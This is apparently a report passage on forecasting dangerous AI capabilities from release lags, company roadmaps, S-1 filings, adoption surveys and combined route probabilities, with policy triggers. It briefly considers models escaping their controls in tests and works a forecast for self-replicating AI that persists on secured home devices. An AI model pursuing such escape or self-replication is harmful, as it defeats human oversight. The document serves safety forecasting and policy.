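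A growing lead can make progress appear to slow. Suppose a company's models improve at a constant rate, but the delay between training and release grows from three months to nine over one year. The public then sees only six months of progress in that year, and a horizon that was doubling every 3.6 months appears to double every 7.2. A forecaster might conclude that the technology had reached its limits when the company had only become more cautious, and would then be surprised if the company released everything at once.

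In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. If a company instead withholds a model from customers but uses it for research, its progress may be smooth even though the public sees a sudden jump.

### What disclosure could add

The most useful disclosure would be the scores of unreleased models on the same tests that outsiders give to public ones, along with the date each model finished training. Forecasters could then measure how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones and tell a delay in releases from a slowdown in progress. They would also want to know how much computing power staff use to run the unreleased models, what work staff give them and whether the models have escaped their controls in tests. METR's review of Anthropic's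 internal data shows that an outside team can examine such information, though Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information, such as details of a new training method that would help rivals or a list of unrepaired flaws that would help criminals. In April, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, so for some of them Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short code calculated from a document without revealing its contents. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the document.

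A company could publish a hash of an unreleased model's test scores and reveal the scores later. Outsiders would eventually learn what the company had known and when, which would improve later forecasts and make it harder to misrepresent the record. But the hash would give no warning on the day it was published, so someone outside the company would also have to see the scores immediately.

A government office could do that without making them public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. At the current pace, a time horizon could grow by almost 80% between two quarterly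 reports. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so forecasters outside the government cannot use them.

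## Making a forecast from roadmaps, spending and adoption data

Forecasters outside government can't see most companies' internal test results, but they can use AI companies' announced plans, spending commitments for computing, reported sales and published studies of how people use their products. Government agencies and economists also survey businesses. Most of this evidence concerns money or use, so forecasters have to work out what it implies about a dangerous capability.

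| Source | What it measures | When it becomes available | Who might distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company roadmaps | What a company intends to build or sell | Months or years ahead | Companies trying to impress investors and recruits |
| Spending commitments | How much a company will bet on future models | Often years ahead | Companies justifying their spending |
| Securities filings | What customers pay for | About a month after each quarter | Companies selling shares, though the law punishes false statements |
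| Business surveys | How many firms use AI | A few weeks after the use | Hardly anyone, but wording matters a lot |
| Company usage reports | How people use one company's products | Months after the use | The company, which chooses what to publish |
| Capability evaluations | What a model can do | Before release or soon after | Developers that train for the tests |

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signs of where AI is heading, but give low ratings to forecasts of specific dates and economic effects. The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, so a highly rated signal may still be a poor guide to when a particular capability will arrive.

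### Roadmaps and outcomes

A roadmap is most useful for capabilities that a company wants for its own use, because sales figures don't cover them. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) also quotes Altman calling these goals the "core thrust of our research program". On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. It still aims to have the researcher by March 2028.

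OpenAI may have made the goal easier over time. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of an interview with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes the planned intern as able to work autonomously on tasks that take a person a few days. The system OpenAI announced in September works "under human direction". Altman's word "assistant" had allowed for human direction, but the need for it makes a practical difference. In OpenAI's data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning.

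Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded itself. A forecaster can allow for this. Suppose you thought OpenAI had a 50% chance of meeting the goal, and would announce success 95% of the time if it met the goal and 50% of the time if it only came close. The announcement should raise your estimate to 66%. A pass from an outside tester who passed 90% of the systems that met the goal and 10% of those that didn't would raise it from 50% to 90%.

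Forecasters can also check a few of Anthropic's plans. On 1 June 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company would release models in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives Anthropic's projected results for the second quarter, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes when the company expected to take in more cash than it spent. The table adds AT&T's forecast for the Picturephone.

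| Plan or projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: a research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic: Mythos-class models on general sale within weeks | Claude Fable 5 came out that month |
| Anthropic: $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion and $974 million |
| Anthropic: positive cash flow by 2027–2028 | Positive in the first half of 2026 |
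| AT&T: a million Picturephone sets by 1980 | Never more than about 500 subscribers |

Anthropic's short-term forecasts were easy to get right, because it already had a Mythos-class model when it promised to release one, and much of the quarter had probably passed when it projected the quarter's results. The two large errors were about customers. AT&T expected far too many, and Anthropic expected too few. Companies also have little reason to remind people of targets they have dropped, so any list of past targets probably makes roadmaps look more reliable than they are.

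Publishing a roadmap can also help make it come true. Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted the trend as a target because each expected to fall behind if it didn't keep up. If OpenAI's rivals treat March 2028 as a date to beat, the announcement may make automated research arrive sooner.

One way to check the 2028 target is to compare it with the trend in task length. OpenAI's agents complete about half of the research jobs that would take a person around two hours. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have, it will double five times between September 2026 and March 2028 and reach 64 hours, or eight working days. A three-month project takes about 480 hours. The agents would reach that length in early 2029, or in 2031 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The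 target looks ambitious if an automated researcher must complete whole projects alone, but OpenAI says it will work under human supervision. A supervisor who can divide a project into week-long parts might find the automated researcher useful by then.

### Spending and sales

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release. However, no regulator has judged whether the contents are accurate, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

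Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts computing costs at 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that share, spending $90 billion a year on computing would require about $187 billion of revenue, so the commitments imply that Anthropic expects its sales to almost triple.

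Reported totals for spending commitments depend on what people count. Huxiu counted more than $530 billion for computing services and leases over eight to ten years, based on the first version of Anthropic's S-1 filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A forecaster who compared the two figures could easily mistake the difference for a surge in spending.

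A large computing budget also gives little idea of which capabilities a company will build, because the company can move computers between projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking skills. In the reinforcement learning (RL) that OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed. Purchases of RL environments would be more specific evidence, but companies keep most of them private.

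Sales figures show more clearly what customers want. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a little of the slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to its rivals'. If so, the slowdown reflects customers switching suppliers more than losing interest in AI.

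A forecaster interested in how much work AI does should also adjust for price, since

revenue = number of tasks × price per task.

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If customers kept spending the same amount, a 40% cut would let them complete 67% more tasks, so flat sales could hide a large increase in use.

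Two accounting practices make AI sales harder to compare. Companies often announce a "run rate", which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its actual revenue that year was $4.6 billion because sales rose sharply during the year. Futurum Group also says Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report net figures. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, a developer reporting gross revenue records $100, while one reporting net revenue records $80.

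The S-1 also gives some idea of which capabilities Anthropic's revenue supports, and much of that revenue seems to come from programmers. SiliconANGLE reports that Claude Code's annualized sales passed $2.5 billion within a year of its general release. Business users who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month, according to Rijo. A forecaster should therefore expect Anthropic to keep improving its models' coding, and some hacking skill to come with it. A few large buyers could still change the company's priorities, because its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm for investors.

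Mowshowitz finds stronger evidence of own-use demand in the filing's text. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic has a reason to make its future sound exciting, but here it also describes a serious weakness in its business.

Current sales can also be a poor guide to future demand. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that better models make more work worth paying for. OpenAI benefits if customers believe this, but the reasoning is sound. If a specialist charges $10,000 to fix a business process, perhaps 100 firms will pay, and the market is $1 million. If an AI agent can do it for $500 and 10,000 firms buy it, the market is $5 million. The value of a capability in the build-lag formula may therefore rise as the technology improves,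 even if people's needs stay the same.

### Surveys and usage data

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. These figures cover only AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the bureau extended the question to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have almost doubled within weeks.

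The newer series has risen steadily, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages the last six surveys and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use it.

Willison had looked at the same survey a year earlier, when a chart from the investment firm Apollo seemed to show AI use declining at large companies. Over the following year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold. The survey counts a firm once whether it writes one email with AI or runs 1,000 coding agents, so it misses growth among existing users. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Most of the company's growth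 therefore came from firms an adoption survey would already have counted.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, which is much higher than the Census figure. The difference probably comes partly from the kinds of firm in each sample, since most American businesses are small. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

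People at AI companies use AI far more heavily than other business users. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at ordinary prices. Over 21 working days, that is about 170 times the $75 a month that Anthropic's non-coding business users spend. Until June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By August, they were working 3.1 days for each day of human work. National surveys would not show this, although it may affect the arrival of dangerous capabilities more than anything ordinary firms do.

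Surveys and usage reports mostly describe the last of the four dates, when a capability is already in wide use. They help predict economic effects and measure the deployment overhang. They help forecast dangerous capabilities mainly by showing which ordinary skills are in growing demand, since developers will probably train those skills further.

### From evidence to a probability

To combine this evidence, a forecaster needs a precise question. "Will AI replicate itself?" is too vague, because models have already done so in simplified tests. A better question is whether, by the end of 2027, somebody will have built a model that can copy itself onto up-to-date home devices with their normal security switched on, and keep the copies running for 30 days without human help. Forecasting when somebody will build such a model is more useful than forecasting when somebody will sell one, because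 a criminal could use it without ever offering it for sale.

The next step is to list the ways it could happen and estimate each one. All the numbers below are invented.

| Route | Reasoning | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of better general models | The trend reaches the necessary skill in mid-2028, with a typical error of a year | 30% |
| Targeted training for lawful customers | Developing it costs $8 million, and security firms would pay $500,000 | 10% |
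| An AI company's own use | Companies can already copy their own models | About 0% |
| States or criminals | About 220 groups could try, each with one chance in 1,000 | 20% |

For the by-product route, the deadline is half a year before the expected date. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one year, the chance that the capability arrives by the deadline is about 31%.

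The customer estimate uses the build-lag formula. The cost must fall by a factor of 16, or four halvings, to match the value. If it halves every six months, that takes two years, until December 2028. If the typical error is nine months, there is about a 10% chance that the capability arrives at least a year earlier.

For states and criminals, the chance that at least one of n groups succeeds, if each has chance p, is

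1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 220 groups has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20%. If cheaper models doubled the number of groups that could try, it would rise to 36%, even if no group became more skilled or more interested. Most of the uncertainty is in each group's chance of success, because nobody outside these groups knows how hard they are trying.

Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same success twice. If a criminal downloads a general model that can already do all this, the success counts toward the by-product route, because nobody had to train the skill deliberately. It counts toward the criminal route only if the model needed extra training or tools.

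The capability fails to appear only if every route fails. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.496,

or about 50%. A forecaster who considered only customers would have said 10%. Better market research would not help much. If the chance from customers turned out to be 20%, the total would rise only to about 55%.

### When all the routes depend on the same progress

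The same technical progress helps all the routes, so they are not really independent. Better coding ability makes general models better at hacking, makes a security company's product cheaper to build, and gives criminals a better free model to start from. If progress is slow, all the routes will probably fail.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the capability becomes feasible by the end of 2027, and that no route can succeed unless it does. To keep the overall chances at 30%, 10% and 20%, the routes must have chances of 50%, 17% and 33% if the capability is feasible. If they are otherwise independent, the total is

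0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.67) = 0.43.

The total falls from 50% to 43% because the routes now tend to succeed in the same possible futures. If the other routes succeeded only when the by-product route did, the total would be 30%. The total could also exceed 50%. For example, criminals might try only if no free model could already do the job, so they would succeed mainly when the by-product route had failed. If no two routes ever succeeded together, the total would be 30% + 10% + 20% = 60%. With these three estimates, the total must be between 30% and 60%, however the routes are connected.

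New evidence changes the forecast more when it concerns technical progress shared by all the routes. If tests showed that existing methods were enough to build the capability, the estimate would rise from 43% to 72%, because all the routes would become more likely. If a survey showed that security firms would pay twice as much, only the customer route would change. A forecaster with limited time should therefore follow technical tests most closely and use market data to judge what people will do once the capability is feasible.

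One outcome can't show whether the method works. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If nobody builds the capability, the customers-only forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and the combined forecast of 43% scores 0.18. If somebody does, the customers-only forecast scores 0.81 and the combined forecast scores 0.32. Over many similar questions, the combined forecasts would score better if more than about 27% of the capabilities appeared. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can yet check forecasts of artificial general intelligence this way, because it hasn't arrived. Forecasts of narrower capabilities with deadlines a year or two away would build up a record much sooner.

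### Which evidence should trigger which policy

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues argued that governments should regulate dangerous capabilities according to what AI systems have been shown to do, but can base economic policy on observed effects. A model that can help design a pathogen, they write, is "concerning when it exists, not when it is commercially available." Governments would therefore need access to models before release and staff able to test them. Job losses and wage changes usually take longer to develop, so officials have more time to respond.

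On this view, the evidence from early 2026 justified quick action on hacking but not on employment. Carlini and colleagues had shown that Mythos Preview could write working exploits, and almost no customers could buy it. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment. Of the rest, slightly more had added workers than had cut them. Overall figures like these could hide serious losses in particular occupations, so governments would still need more detailed data.

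Sarma and colleagues think governments should start preparing now. Expanding retraining or unemployment insurance can take years of legislation, and a sudden wave of automation could leave workers unprotected in the meantime. Safety rules also take time. If a government needs a year to hire testers and write a rule, METR's time horizons could grow tenfold before the rule is ready. It would be more sensible for governments to use forecasts to decide when to prepare and demonstrated abilities to decide when to restrict a model.

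| Decision | Evidence to act on |
|---|---|
| Hire testers, plan defences, design retraining schemes | A forecast |
| Restrict a model or require safeguards | A dangerous ability shown in tests |
| Pay for retraining or extra unemployment support | Observed changes in jobs and wages |
| Fund research and education | No particular trigger, since stopping and starting wastes money |

The forecasting method can change whether a government prepares. Suppose that preparing for self-replicating AI costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if the capability arrived. With a forecast of 10%, based only on customers, the expected benefit is $5 million, so the government would not prepare. With the combined forecast of 43%, the expected benefit is about $21 million, about twice the cost, so the government would prepare.

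Narayanan and Kapoor put more emphasis on how slowly people adopt new technology. Sarma and colleagues cite them and economic historians for the finding that electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to use it. The survey results fit this pattern, since most firms report little effect from AI so far. But software spreads faster than electric motors, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Both groups' arguments support waiting for evidence before making large changes to employment policy, though Sarma and colleagues worry more that the evidence could arrive suddenly.

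Slow adoption is less reassuring about crime, because one criminal group can cause serious harm while most firms are still experimenting. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive when they argue that attackers still have to overcome practical obstacles, so an ability shown in a laboratory may not give them an advantage in the real world. Sarma and colleagues accept this, and say that tests should consider whether a new capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. They still want safety policy to assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because building a testing office too soon does much less harm than facing a dangerous capability unprepared. Critics of early regulation can reply that badly designed rules also do harm, such as keeping small companies out of the market, but that is a better argument against early restrictions than against early testing.

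Sarma and colleagues recommend using agreed events as reasons to reconsider policy, rather than as thresholds that trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and governments changed little in response. One of the proposed events is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks alone. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps growing at the recent rate measured by METR, public models would reach tasks of two working weeks, at a 50% success rate, around May 2027.

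Another of their examples is the point at which AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. This would be hard to apply, as OpenAI's figures show. Agents did about three-quarters of the work in its research organisation in August 2026 when measured by hours, but people still made nearly all the decisions about what to study and which results to pursue. Officials would need to choose a measure before the results came in, or each side could pick the one that supported what it already wanted.
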